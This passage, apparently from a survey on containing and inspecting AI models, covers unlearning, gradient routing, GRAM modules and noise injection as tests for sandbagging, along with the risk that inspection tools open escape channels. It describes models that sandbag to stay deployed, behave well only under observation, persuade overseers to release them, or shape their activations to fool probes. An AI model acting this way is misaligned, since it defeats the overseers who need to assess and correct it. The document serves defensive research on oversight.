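One remedy is to train a new model on the unlearned model's outputs. The new model can copy only what the old one still does, which includes little of the suppressed knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way relearned the removed skill much more slowly. They also tried a variant that needs less computation, which damages the old model's weights with random noise and then repairs them with the same kind of training. Both methods take far more computation than ordinary unlearning and produce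 a different model, which needs its own safety tests.

The risk of relearning depends on who can change the boxed model's weights. A model with fixed weights can't retrain itself, so shallow unlearning may be enough for a single experiment, provided the model can't regain the skill another way, such as by reading a chess manual in the box. Shallow unlearning is much less reassuring if the developer plans to train the model further, somebody might copy the weights, or the model keeps learning as it works. Training for another purpose could also accidentally restore a removed skill, so overseers should repeat the tests after every update.

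## Studying a model with abilities removed or weakened

Unlearning often fails because ordinary training doesn't put a skill in any particular place, so developers who want to remove it later have to guess which weights hold it. They can avoid guessing by choosing which weights will hold the skill before training starts. If they can't say which skill worries them, they can weaken the whole model and study that instead.

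### Choosing where a model learns a skill

In ordinary training, almost every weight changes a little after the model reads a text. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the prediction error rises as the weight increases, and training subtracts a small multiple of it. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the text:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m(x)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of each step, and $m(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ may change the weight $w$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the developers reserve some weights for chess and set $\eta$ to 0.01. A chess text gives a gradient of 2 for a reserved weight and 3 for an ordinary one. The reserved weight falls by 0.02, and the ordinary one doesn't change because its $m(x)$ is 0. Over many texts, the model's chess ability builds up in the reserved weights, which the developers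 can delete after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They applied their masks to the gradients of activations, which controls the weights less directly than the formula does. In one experiment they routed everything a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

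Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region of the network handles part of a subject, it also reduces the error on related texts, so training does less to teach the subject to the other weights. This helps when labels are incomplete, as they nearly always are. The researchers tried to remove the subject of forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories. When they had labelled only some of the stories on that subject, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of it than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data did.

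However, the deletion also damaged the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief training on web text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers then tried to restore the biology by training on two examples, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts, compared with 0.03 on web text.

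### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the weights themselves, as in the formula. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text on that subject updates only the reserved weights. During training on text that is clearly about something else, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. Text that the developers aren't sure about updates all the weights as usual.

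The researchers first removed Spanish from a model with 64 million weights trained on English and Spanish stories. To imitate poor labelling, they put some Spanish stories in the unsure group. In one run, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or about 0.7% of the total. This leakage decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest was tiny by current standards.

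They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, and retrained it until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had seen everything:

| Method of removal | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---:|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
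| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The unlearning method, from *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushes activations towards a random direction. The masked model may resist retraining partly because it is slightly worse at everything. It needed about 5 or 6% more computing power to reach a given level of general knowledge. In the later stages of retraining, it improved much like an equally weak model that had never seen the biology articles.

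### GRAM's removable modules

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds new neurons instead of reserving existing ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Every layer receives a small group of extra neurons for each category of text, and all the groups for one category together form a removable module. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately, and $E_i$ is the extra group for category $i$, the output is

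$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. After training, the developers can switch a module off or delete its neurons altogether.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a training rule under which only the virology module learns from virology text. The model can use its general knowledge to make predictions about that text, but the general weights are frozen. In their experiments, Roland and colleagues applied the freeze only partially, letting the general weights learn from about 30% of the batches from a module's category in the first test and 50% in the second. Letting the general weights learn makes the model better at virology with the module on, but it also leaves more virology knowledge in the model after the module is removed. On some batches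 of general text, the software switches on a random module so that the model's general performance doesn't depend on whether a module is present.

### Three tests of GRAM

Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on virology means the ordinary model had reached the weakened model's prediction error after 60% of its training. Ideally, the score is close to 1 on everything the developers want to keep and as low as possible on the rest.

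The first test used a model with 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For comparison, the researchers trained five separate models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with one each. On the topics they kept, GRAM scored 0.95 and the filtered models 0.96. With only the module for stories about aliens switched on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, while the filtered model that kept the alien stories scored 0.65. Scores on the missing topic are this high because a model that has never read about a deadline can still predict most of the words in such a story from general English.

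For the second test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. The four categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations. They compared five of these with separately filtered models, which took five times as much computing power to train, and got similar results. The virology module worked equally well when all four modules were on, although the model had never trained that way.

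In this test, Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge by training on 512 passages from each missing category, or about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But this attack was small compared with the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. They expect a larger one would partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

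GRAM outperformed filtering most clearly when half of the training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on the deleted categories, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). The filtered models learned from every unlabelled virology paper as if it were general text, whereas in GRAM much of that learning probably went into the virology module through absorption.

The third test covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between what the models kept and what they lost was wider in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to virology or nuclear physics.

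Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the researchers used the same half million tokens to retrain every size, while the original training data grew with model size. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the retraining being smaller relative to the original training. They trained the models with 2 billion and 5 billion weights only once each, and the largest GRAM model had an unusually high virology score, which they attribute to their training settings.

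Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will. All the scores measure next-token prediction, and a model that predicts papers on cybersecurity poorly might still be able to break into a server. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. The most fundamental problem is that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Much of what somebody needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and removing a module that held all of it would make the model useless for most purposes.

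### When the model itself is the danger

GRAM is designed for access control, where the threat is a user who wants knowledge that the developer would rather withhold. Containing a model that might itself cause harm is easier in one respect because, as with unlearning, a model with fixed weights can't retrain itself. It also can't switch a module back on unless it gets into the software that controls the module. Overseers who didn't fully trust their container could first test an agent without its cybersecurity module, then repeat the task in a stronger container with the module on and the same seed to see what the module contributed.

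In other respects the problem is harder. Developers can collect texts about virology, but they can't easily separate the texts that teach a model to plan, persuade people or notice that somebody is watching, because so much human writing teaches these things. Deleting knowledge also doesn't change the model's goals. A model that was trying to leave its container would presumably still try without the cybersecurity module, and it might work out what it lacked from its general programming knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that anyone could temporarily restore deleted knowledge by putting it in the prompt, as is already possible with filtering.

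One experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closer to removing a goal. They trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost, and wanted it to go only to Diamond. In most episodes the training program couldn't identify which square the agent had reached, and the agent could detect which episodes these were. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid Ghost when the program could check and to go to a nearby Ghost when the program couldn't.

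The researchers then gave the agent two modules. When the program could check, only the module for the square the agent had reached learned from the episode. When it couldn't, the whole agent learned in the usual way. After training, they removed all but the Diamond module, and the agent headed for Diamond even when the program couldn't check. With checks on 5% of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with checks on six times as many squares.

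This addresses what overseers of a boxed model worry about most, that it behaves well only while somebody is watching. But the researchers knew both of the agent's goals in advance, and each goal made sense without the other. They acknowledge that an agent won't generally behave coherently after part of it is removed. To use the method on a language model, developers would also have to label at least some episodes in which it pursued the wrong goal.

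Cloud and colleagues suggest another use that would suit a container: leaving a module in place and monitoring its activity. If a cybersecurity module became strongly active while the agent was meant to be summarising emails, that could set off a tripwire. The developers wouldn't need to train a probe because they would already know which part of the model to monitor.

### Weakening the whole model with noise

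Overseers don't have to know where a skill is to weaken a model. They can add a random number to every weight:

$$w' = w + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The random numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, and $\sigma$ controls how large they tend to be. Low noise has little effect, while high noise turns the model's output into gibberish. Overseers can also add noise to the activations as the model runs, instead of to the weights.

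Noise might expose a model that is sandbagging. Such a model can find the right answer but has some mechanism that stops it from giving that answer, and noise may break this mechanism before it breaks the model's ability. Suppose a sandbagging model knows every answer on a test and withholds them all. At some level of noise, its knowledge still works on 80% of the questions and its suppression fails on 50%, independently of each other. It now answers $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$ correctly, up from zero, while an honest model with the same knowledge drops from 100% to 80%.

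The argument depends on suppression being more fragile than knowledge. If noise leaves the knowledge working on 10% of the questions and the suppression working on 90%, the sandbagging model scores only 1%, and the overseers learn nothing.

### Poser

In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) built a set of models to test whether researchers could recognise hidden misbehaviour from a model's internals. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between two actions in short role-playing scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, while the other half chose the harmful one when they were unlikely to get caught, for example in scenarios where security was poor. Matching each of the 18 well-behaved models with each of the 18 others gave 324 pairs.

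In each pair, a detection method had to pick out the model that misbehaved, using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer. Comparing the models' confidence in their answers identified the right model 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Clymer and colleagues first looked for a direction in the activations that represented the idea that misbehaving was safe. Adding this direction identified the bad model in every pair, but so did subtracting it, and adding a random vector at a middle layer identified it in 98% of pairs. The direction apparently worked because it disturbed the activations rather than because of what it represented.

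In another method, researchers fine-tuned both models to misbehave and picked the one that learned faster. This identified the right model in 90% of pairs when they adjusted a small set of added weights, but in only 63% when they adjusted the whole model. Looking for suspicious concepts in the activations identified the right model in 71% of pairs.

The noise result is less useful to overseers than the 98% figure suggests. Overseers usually have one model and don't know whether it is hiding anything, whereas Poser provided a well-behaved model for comparison, and it was known that exactly one of the two was bad. The 324 pairs also contain only 36 models, all derived from the same model and trained in similar ways. These models only had to choose between two options.

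### Noise as a test for sandbagging

Later in 2024 a larger group tried noise on individual models. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to the weights in small steps and repeated the sequence with five different seeds. They measured the result with an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

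The models instructed to do badly scored higher with noise in all 17 combinations of model and test for which the researchers had enough runs to check statistical significance. The size of the effect varied widely. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a Llama model with 8 billion weights had a ratio $\phi$ of 1.18 when sandbagging and 1.07 when trying its best, but on school science questions the figures were 1.97 and 1.03. Since $\phi$ uses the best of many attempts, luck alone can push it above 1 for a model that isn't sandbagging. It can also be very large when the score without noise is close to zero.

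The method also worked on two password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. On school maths problems, one of the models had a ratio of 5 without the password and exactly 1 with it.

Tice and colleagues' most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights. It was told to do its best, but while searching a set of files for the test, it found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It then answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly. Two of the noisy versions answered all 30 correctly, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if 500 noisy versions each had a two-thirds chance on every question, the chance that any of them would get a perfect score is about 0.3%. When the note instead said that the model would not be deployed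 if it did badly, the ratio was only 1.075.

Later results were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute added noise to two models with 70 billion weights that colleagues had trained to sandbag without obvious signs. The average ratio of the score with noise to the score without it was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. A model that scores 50% without noise would therefore score 54.7% or 51.9% with it. The models often improved with noise even after receiving the password, so a higher score could simply mean that the original prompt hadn't brought out their best work. When the researchers merely told models to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2, so the method seems to depend heavily on how the model came to underperform.

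Other tests of noise on models that hide information or abilities also failed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that adding noise to activations did not significantly help auditors investigating three kinds of secret-keeping model. The post *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes noise as "surprisingly ineffective" in one password-locked test, although its author expected better algorithms to help. A reader pointed out that on very complex tasks, noise might destroy a model's ability long before it stops the deception. More precise changes may work better than noise. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) used targeted activation edits to restore withheld ability in most of the small models they tested.

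### Restoring ability in steps

Another proposal is to start with a model so impaired that it can do almost nothing, then restore its ability in small steps. At each step, the overseers predict the model's next test score from the earlier ones. If the measured score falls well short of the prediction, they stop and investigate before restoring any more. This lets them see how slightly weaker versions behave before they run the full model.

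They could reduce the noise a little at a time or, for a single skill, gradually turn up a GRAM module. Roland and colleagues found that multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1 restored the skill by degrees without affecting general performance.

Suppose a model takes a test of hacking skills at four levels of impairment:

| Step | Expected score | Measured score |
|---|---:|---:|
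| 1 | none | 20% |
| 2 | none | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 65% | 51% |

The score rose by 15 points at each of the first two steps and by only 1 point at the last. One explanation is that the model at step 4 was capable enough to recognise the test, or to see a reason for doing badly on it, and began to underperform deliberately.

Chance may also explain the 14-point gap. With 100 different questions at each step, random variation gives the fourth score a standard error of 5 points. The prediction is less certain because it extends a line through three uncertain scores. Together, these uncertainties give the gap a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 questions per step, the gap's standard error would fall to just under 3 points, making chance a very unlikely explanation.

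Even a real gap can have an innocent cause. Test scores seldom rise in a straight line, because a model gets the easy questions first and may not know enough to answer the rest at any level of impairment. Halving the noise also doesn't restore half of the lost ability, and the last reduction may have made little difference to this skill. The stronger model might write answers that exceed the length limit or use a format that the marking program rejects. It may also again be able to recognize that the questions are about hacking, and refuse some of them.

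Overseers can check several of these explanations by looking for refusals and formatting errors in the answers. They can also repeat the same steps on a similar model they have reason to trust. If that model's score flattens at the same point, the test or the impairment is probably responsible.

They could also train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers. Taylor and colleagues found that a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of their sandbagging models on that task. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, so a jump from 51% to 65% would show what the model could do but not why it had scored lower before. A steady rise doesn't prove that a model is honest either. If the model withheld a fifth of its correct answers at every step, its scores would be lower but would still rise steadily.

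Tice and colleagues' results give some support to the proposal, because lowering the noise step by step in effect restores the model's ability. Their sandbagging models performed better as the noise decreased, then worse once there was too little noise to disrupt the sandbagging. But Taylor and colleagues found a weaker effect, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary unevenness in how performance changes as the noise decreases.

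### Why a weakened model may behave differently

A weakened model may be harmless only because it can't carry out a plan. Suppose copying itself to another computer takes ten steps, and the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time. It completes all ten in about 3% of attempts. If restoring some of its ability raises the success rate per step to 95%, it completes all ten in about 60% of attempts. Its success rate on single steps has risen by only about a third, but it now succeeds in copying itself about 21 times as often. A model that often fails may also not try, so overseers who saw no attempts at the weaker stage could wrongly conclude that a more capable version wouldn't try either.

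Weakening a model can also create behaviour that the full model doesn't have. Noise can change behaviour just by disturbing the model's activations, as Anthropic's control directions can, so a harmful answer may come from the damage rather than from a hidden goal. Deleting a module could also remove some of the model's caution, as suppressing a concept can.

A model may also be able to detect interference. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation LawZero showed eight open models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one sentence. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model could identify the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most did so perfectly. Over much of that range of strengths, the models could still answer simple questions about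 the sentences, so they weren't just picking whichever sentence stood out.

If a model can recognise noise as a sign of testing, it might behave well until the noise stops. The experiment doesn't show that models do this. It also gave each model an undisturbed sentence for comparison, which the model wouldn't have if the noise affected everything it read. When the researchers showed only one sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, most models still answered yes more often as the noise increased. But the question drew attention to the disturbance, and a model working on another task might not notice it.

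## The risk that inspection itself opens a channel

Containment limits the ways a model can affect anything outside its box, and every tool for reading the model's activations adds another way. A probe's score can set off an alarm, and a verbalizer's report can change what an overseer believes. Since the model's own computation produces the activations, a capable enough model might shape them to mislead the overseer or to interfere with the software that processes the reading.

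The problem is older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the owner also receives a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, since the owner has to receive it. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as the computer's speed, which a program can vary in a pattern that another program detects.

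A probe's score resembles the bill in Lampson's confinement problem, because overseers need it and it can carry more information than they intended. Lampson noted that restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the customer can accept some leakage, limiting a covert channel's capacity is easier than closing it. Lampson also required any program that a confined program calls to be trusted or confined itself. By the same reasoning, a tool that reads a boxed model needs its own box unless overseers have good grounds for trusting it.

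### Benefit and risk per bit

In 2022 a team on a training programme for AI safety researchers posted a model of this trade-off on LessWrong. The model is a game that starts when an AGI emerges, possibly without warning, in a box made up of failsafes. The AGI may try to escape at any time. If it gets past all the failsafes before anybody notices, the game ends. If it fails, the researchers studying it can retrain it or shelve the project. They study the AGI by opening information channels, each of which teaches them something but also gives the AGI a chance to influence them. The game also ends if they release the AGI, which the team expected them to do eventually under pressure from managers and competitors. The researchers therefore want to learn as much as they safely can before then.

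Babcock and colleagues thought the AGI would most likely escape by manipulating people. Their example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, shared confidential information about it and lost his job, although LaMDA almost certainly had no plan to manipulate him. They also cite role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AGI and persuaded the people playing its guards to release him, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Other players later repeated the result. These cases show how persuasive a conversation can be, but they are little evidence that a probe's score or a list of features could persuade people in the same way.

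The team's rule is to open a channel only if the expected benefit per bit exceeds the expected cost per bit:

$$\frac{B}{n} > \frac{p\,L}{n}$$

Here $B$ is the scientific benefit, $n$ the number of bits, $p$ the amount by which the channel raises the probability of escape, and $L$ the harm an escape would do. Dividing both sides by $n$ doesn't change the decision about a single channel, but it lets researchers rank channels and decide when to stop reading.

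They would begin with automated tests that return a single percentage. If the AGI passed, they would run experiments that return more data and look for specific signs of misbehaviour. Next they would use coarse interpretability tools to get a rough idea of its goals, and only then finer tools to look for deception. If the AGI failed at any stage, they would retrain or shelve it. Even if it passed every test, the team strongly recommended testing it further rather than releasing it, because so little was known about making an AGI safe.

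Once a model is capable enough, the project should therefore remove an interpretability tool, or even a researcher, unless the information gained justifies the risk. For weak models, extra channels are worth having because they add little danger and may reveal something about later systems of the same kind.

### A pass mark and a pile of reports

Suppose an escape would do 1,000,000 units of harm. An automated test returns one bit, pass or fail, which is worth 1 unit to the overseers. A researcher could also read 100 verbalizer descriptions of 500 tokens each. At about 2 bits per token, the descriptions contain 100,000 bits. They are worth 2,000 units in total, far more than the test result, but only 0.02 units per bit, compared with 1 unit per bit for the test.

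The cost of a bit depends on how capable the model is and how secure the box is:

| Model and box | Added escape risk per bit | Cost per bit | Get the verdict? | Read the reports? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary box | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| Capable model, ordinary box | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Capable model, strong box | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
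| Far more capable model, strong box | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | No | No |

With the capable model in the ordinary box, reading all the reports adds about 1% to the chance of escape. This creates an expected loss of 10,000 units, compared with a benefit of 2,000. A box ten times as secure reduces the expected loss to 1,000, so the overseers may do better to improve the box than to give up the information.

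The researcher could also read fewer descriptions. If the ten nearest to an alarm supply 1,500 of the 2,000 units, they are worth 0.15 units per bit, which justifies reading them even in the ordinary box. The other ninety are worth less than 0.01 units per bit, so the researcher should not read them.

Nobody knows these numbers. The decision about the reports changes when the risk per bit passes 1 in 50 million, and no experiment could distinguish risks that small. The 2022 team admitted that the benefit and the risk would be hard to predict. They suggested comparing boxes through a contest in which persuasion experts play the AGI. Another player earns points by getting answers to scientific questions from the experts, and loses many points if the experts talk their way out. Such a contest could expose a bad box, but it would test the box only against human persuaders.

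### What a count of bits leaves out

The team also doubted that raw bits were the right measure. The same information may be more dangerous if researchers have to absorb it quickly, because people judge better when they have time to think. An AGI might also hide its intentions in some channels but not others, so the same number of bits could be more informative in one channel than in another.

The risk also depends on what people do with a reading. If the overseers release a model whenever it passes, one bit is enough to free it. A billion bits of activations in a sealed archive have no effect until somebody opens the archive. The verdict in the example is therefore low-risk only if a pass doesn't by itself relax the model's containment. A fail can safely trigger a shutdown, though false alarms will cause some needless ones.

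A new channel adds less risk when the model already has a wide one. Someone who reads thousands of pages of a model's ordinary output takes on little extra risk by also looking at one probe score per page. A verbalizer's report may be riskier than its length suggests, because readers can take it for the model's private thoughts. An overseer will probably discount a boxed model's promise in a chat never to harm anyone, but may believe it if the verbalizer's report also describes the model as sincere. That trust is reasonable if the report is accurate, but if the model can influence the report, it can make a false promise more convincing.

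Peter S. Park, a member of the team, later argued that the benefits of inspection are also smaller than many researchers hope. A model's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its internals, so a sign that reveals deception in the box may not reveal it outside. He compared this with how scientists learned that evolution gave animals a drive for sex, which doesn't always lead to offspring. They learned it mainly from behaviour and hardly at all from genes. He would rather run the model in an accurate copy of the environment where it will work.

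A former neuroscientist objected that overseers can apply some tools directly to the weights before they run the model, and that the model probably doesn't know which tools they have. Ordinary output would then be an easier channel for the model to exploit. Park replied that tests of behaviour still give more information for the risk involved, and that people better understand how to make them safe.

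Park prefers realistic copies, but a model that recognises a copy may behave well only there, and overseers hope to detect this by inspecting the model. Inspection has also had at least one clear benefit, when the verbalizer helped Anthropic's auditors trace Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data. But the model had no apparent reason to hide that fault, and Park's doubts are mainly about deception.

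### Could a model take over the tool that reads it?

In *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022), Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger claim about superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He says it could produce internal patterns that compromise whatever software reads them, without having to persuade anybody. He argues that interpretability tools are too complex for anyone to prove them free of flaws, so they will have flaws, and a sufficiently intelligent system will find them. He points out that people have already made DNA that can infect the computer sequencing it. If developers also use a tool's readings to adjust the model during training, a compromised tool could alter the model's weights. Ruthenis concludes that developers have to make an AI safe before it becomes superintelligent, because no tool will help them afterwards.

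One commenter replied that developers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws, because such an interface is much simpler than the model or its training environment. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* similarly argues that a flaw exists only where somebody has made a mistake. Its example is seL4, a mathematically verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer) that now runs in safety-critical systems.

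A verbalizer may have billions of weights, and nobody can prove that what it writes is true. But the code that runs it does much the same arithmetic whatever the activations contain, and does not need to execute them as instructions. A corrupted reading is therefore more likely to mislead people than to take over the machine. The danger increases if the verbalizer's text goes to an automated auditor that can run commands, because the auditor might act on it.

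The same commenter pointed out that an automatic shutdown needs no human reader. If a tool cuts the power whenever it detects a certain plan, the model has nobody to persuade. Ruthenis agreed that this use was "pretty secure" but thought a superintelligence would break the tool so that the shutdown never triggered. That would be bad for overseers who rely on the tool, but it wouldn't necessarily give the model a way out.

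He also considered training the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The system could then affect nothing outside the encrypted computation, and overseers could decrypt only the interpretability results, on an isolated machine. The commenter thought this would never be practical in time, and Ruthenis leaned towards agreeing. He added that the overseers would still base decisions on the results, so a superintelligence would give them results they liked.

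Other commenters objected that weaker systems will be dangerous first. One argued that human-level AGI could already be a serious threat, and that humans are nowhere near clever enough to do what Ruthenis describes. Ruthenis answered that a slightly dangerous system might become an extremely dangerous one very quickly, and that developers could easily miss the change.

His conclusion assumes that the tool contains a flaw that activations can trigger, and that the model knows enough about the tool to exploit it. The model may also have to succeed without feedback. Human attackers usually try something, watch the response and adjust, but a boxed model that never sees the tool's output can't. A superintelligence might manage anyway, though he doesn't show how capable a system would have to be.

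The replies also depend on assumptions. A narrow interface is useful only if the important information fits through it, which is true of a probe's score but not of a verbalizer's report. Automatic shutdown requires a detector that works and overseers who will tolerate its false alarms. The point about weaker systems assumes a reasonably long period in which models are dangerous but not yet superhuman. If there is such a period, overseers have good reason to inspect models during it, and Ruthenis also wants the problem solved by the end of it. His argument is therefore a weak case against inspecting present models. The breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 involved internet access, and the accounts don't mention an interpretability tool as the way out.

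### Safer ways to read a model

Developers usually write debuggers, which inspect other programs, to examine software that may be faulty rather than hostile. Babcock and colleagues warned that ordinary debuggers may have flaws that let a program escape or display false information, and they called for hardened versions. This goes further than their requirement of trustworthy logs, because the debugger itself has to withstand an attack. Languages such as Rust prevent many common memory errors, but programs written in them often depend on older libraries without that protection, and no language can rule out hardware faults.

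Mickens and colleagues want to formally verify Guillotine's hypervisor, as seL4's developers did with their kernel. They admit that this takes a lot of work. Verification is feasible only if the hypervisor stays small, so their design leaves out many functions of ordinary hypervisors. If the hypervisor fails one of its own checks while running, it restarts with the whole system offline.

Guillotine also makes the path for reading almost one-way. The hypervisor can read a paused model's memory, but the model's processors have no physical connection to the hypervisor's. The model can still leave requests in a shared area, and the hardware limits how often these requests can interrupt the hypervisor. But the design places the misbehaviour detector inside the hypervisor and treats it as trusted. If the detector includes a verbalizer, that trust is hard to justify. It would be safer to run the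 verbalizer on a separate machine that receives a copy of the activations and can return only a short result.

Overseers can further separate the model from the inspection tool by replaying the run. They can recompute the activations from the token record on a different machine and wipe that machine afterwards. Because the tokens are fixed, the model can't change its actions in response to the inspection. The replay still reproduces the original activations, though, so the tool needs protection from them. A tripwire has to work during the live run, so overseers might use a simple probe for that and keep the more complex tools for the replay.

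They should also limit how much a tool can report. A three-digit score can carry about 10 bits, whereas a four-level rating carries 2. Giving every token in a 100,000-token run a three-digit score could carry about a million bits, but a form with twelve yes-or-no questions about the whole run carries only twelve. The form should arrive at a fixed time, because a model that can influence the timing can use it to send information. Urgent alarms can't wait, but they can be safe exceptions if all they do is halt the run.

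A language model could fill in such a form from a verbalizer's descriptions. By Lampson's rule, this second model would need a box too, because it reads text that the studied model may have influenced. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses, so overseers should reset the second model after each run. A form can miss what its designers don't expect. In the case of the Russian replies, nobody would have thought to ask whether the model that wrote them took English-speaking users for Russians, so the auditors needed free text to find out. A reasonable compromise is to use the form to select a few passages, then give people plenty of time to read them.

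The people who read those passages shouldn't be able to loosen the model's containment. They can send recommendations to administrators who haven't read the text, although a misled reader might still write a misleading recommendation. Having a second person independently read a different run reduces that risk. Guillotine's vote among administrators would also be a safeguard.

The same separation should apply to software. Guillotine's hypervisor can both read and change a model's internal state. Overseers could instead use a separate program to steer and ablate a copy of the model, so that the tool that reads the live model cannot change it. Ruthenis worried about an indirect route to the weights, which overseers can close by keeping the tool's readings out of training.

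The tools become less safe if the model knows how they work. A comment on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* recommends keeping interpretability research off the internet, where future models could learn from it. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, such as the apparent error in the published code for Apollo's deception probe. Researchers could instead publish their methods but keep the layers, thresholds and questions they use for a particular box out of the boxed model's training data and prompts.

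## Which of these abilities weaken as models become more capable

Suppose a boxed model has a tripwire that fires when a probe detects a plan to copy files out of the container. The tripwire works on the current model but could fail on a more capable one in three ways. The new model might plan in terms that match no human concept, so the overseers would no longer understand the activations they read. It might be able to influence those readings, for example by keeping the probe's score low. Or the alarm might be correct but the overseers unable to act on it, because the box has already failed, the model has persuaded them that the alarm is false, or the losses from halting the model would be too great.

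These losses threaten different abilities. Researchers have measured some of the losses in current models, while others are conjectures about systems that don't exist yet.

| Power | What it rests on | What threatens it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | Concepts that people or their tools can recognise, in activations the model doesn't adjust for its readers | Loss of understanding, influence by the model | Measured: current models can sometimes sense and adjust their activations. Conjecture: concepts become too alien to read |
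| Pausing | Control of the processors and willingness to use it | Loss of the ability to act | Measured: models under test reached outside systems in 2026. Conjecture: a boxed model talks its overseers out of a halt |
| Replay | Saved tokens and weights, and a fixed order of addition | Loss of the ability to act, if the box fails | Measured: 1,000 identical completions from a model with 235 billion parameters |
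| Fixed seeds | Random draws that come from outside the model | Loss of the ability to act, if the box fails | Measured: one output per prompt in deterministic mode, up to 18 in normal mode |
| Ablation | Knowing which weights or directions to remove | Loss of understanding, influence by the model | Measured: models sometimes notice added directions. Conjecture: dangerous skills become harder to separate from useful ones |

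### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected the loss of understanding to come late. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this view that year in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed the description was fairly accurate.

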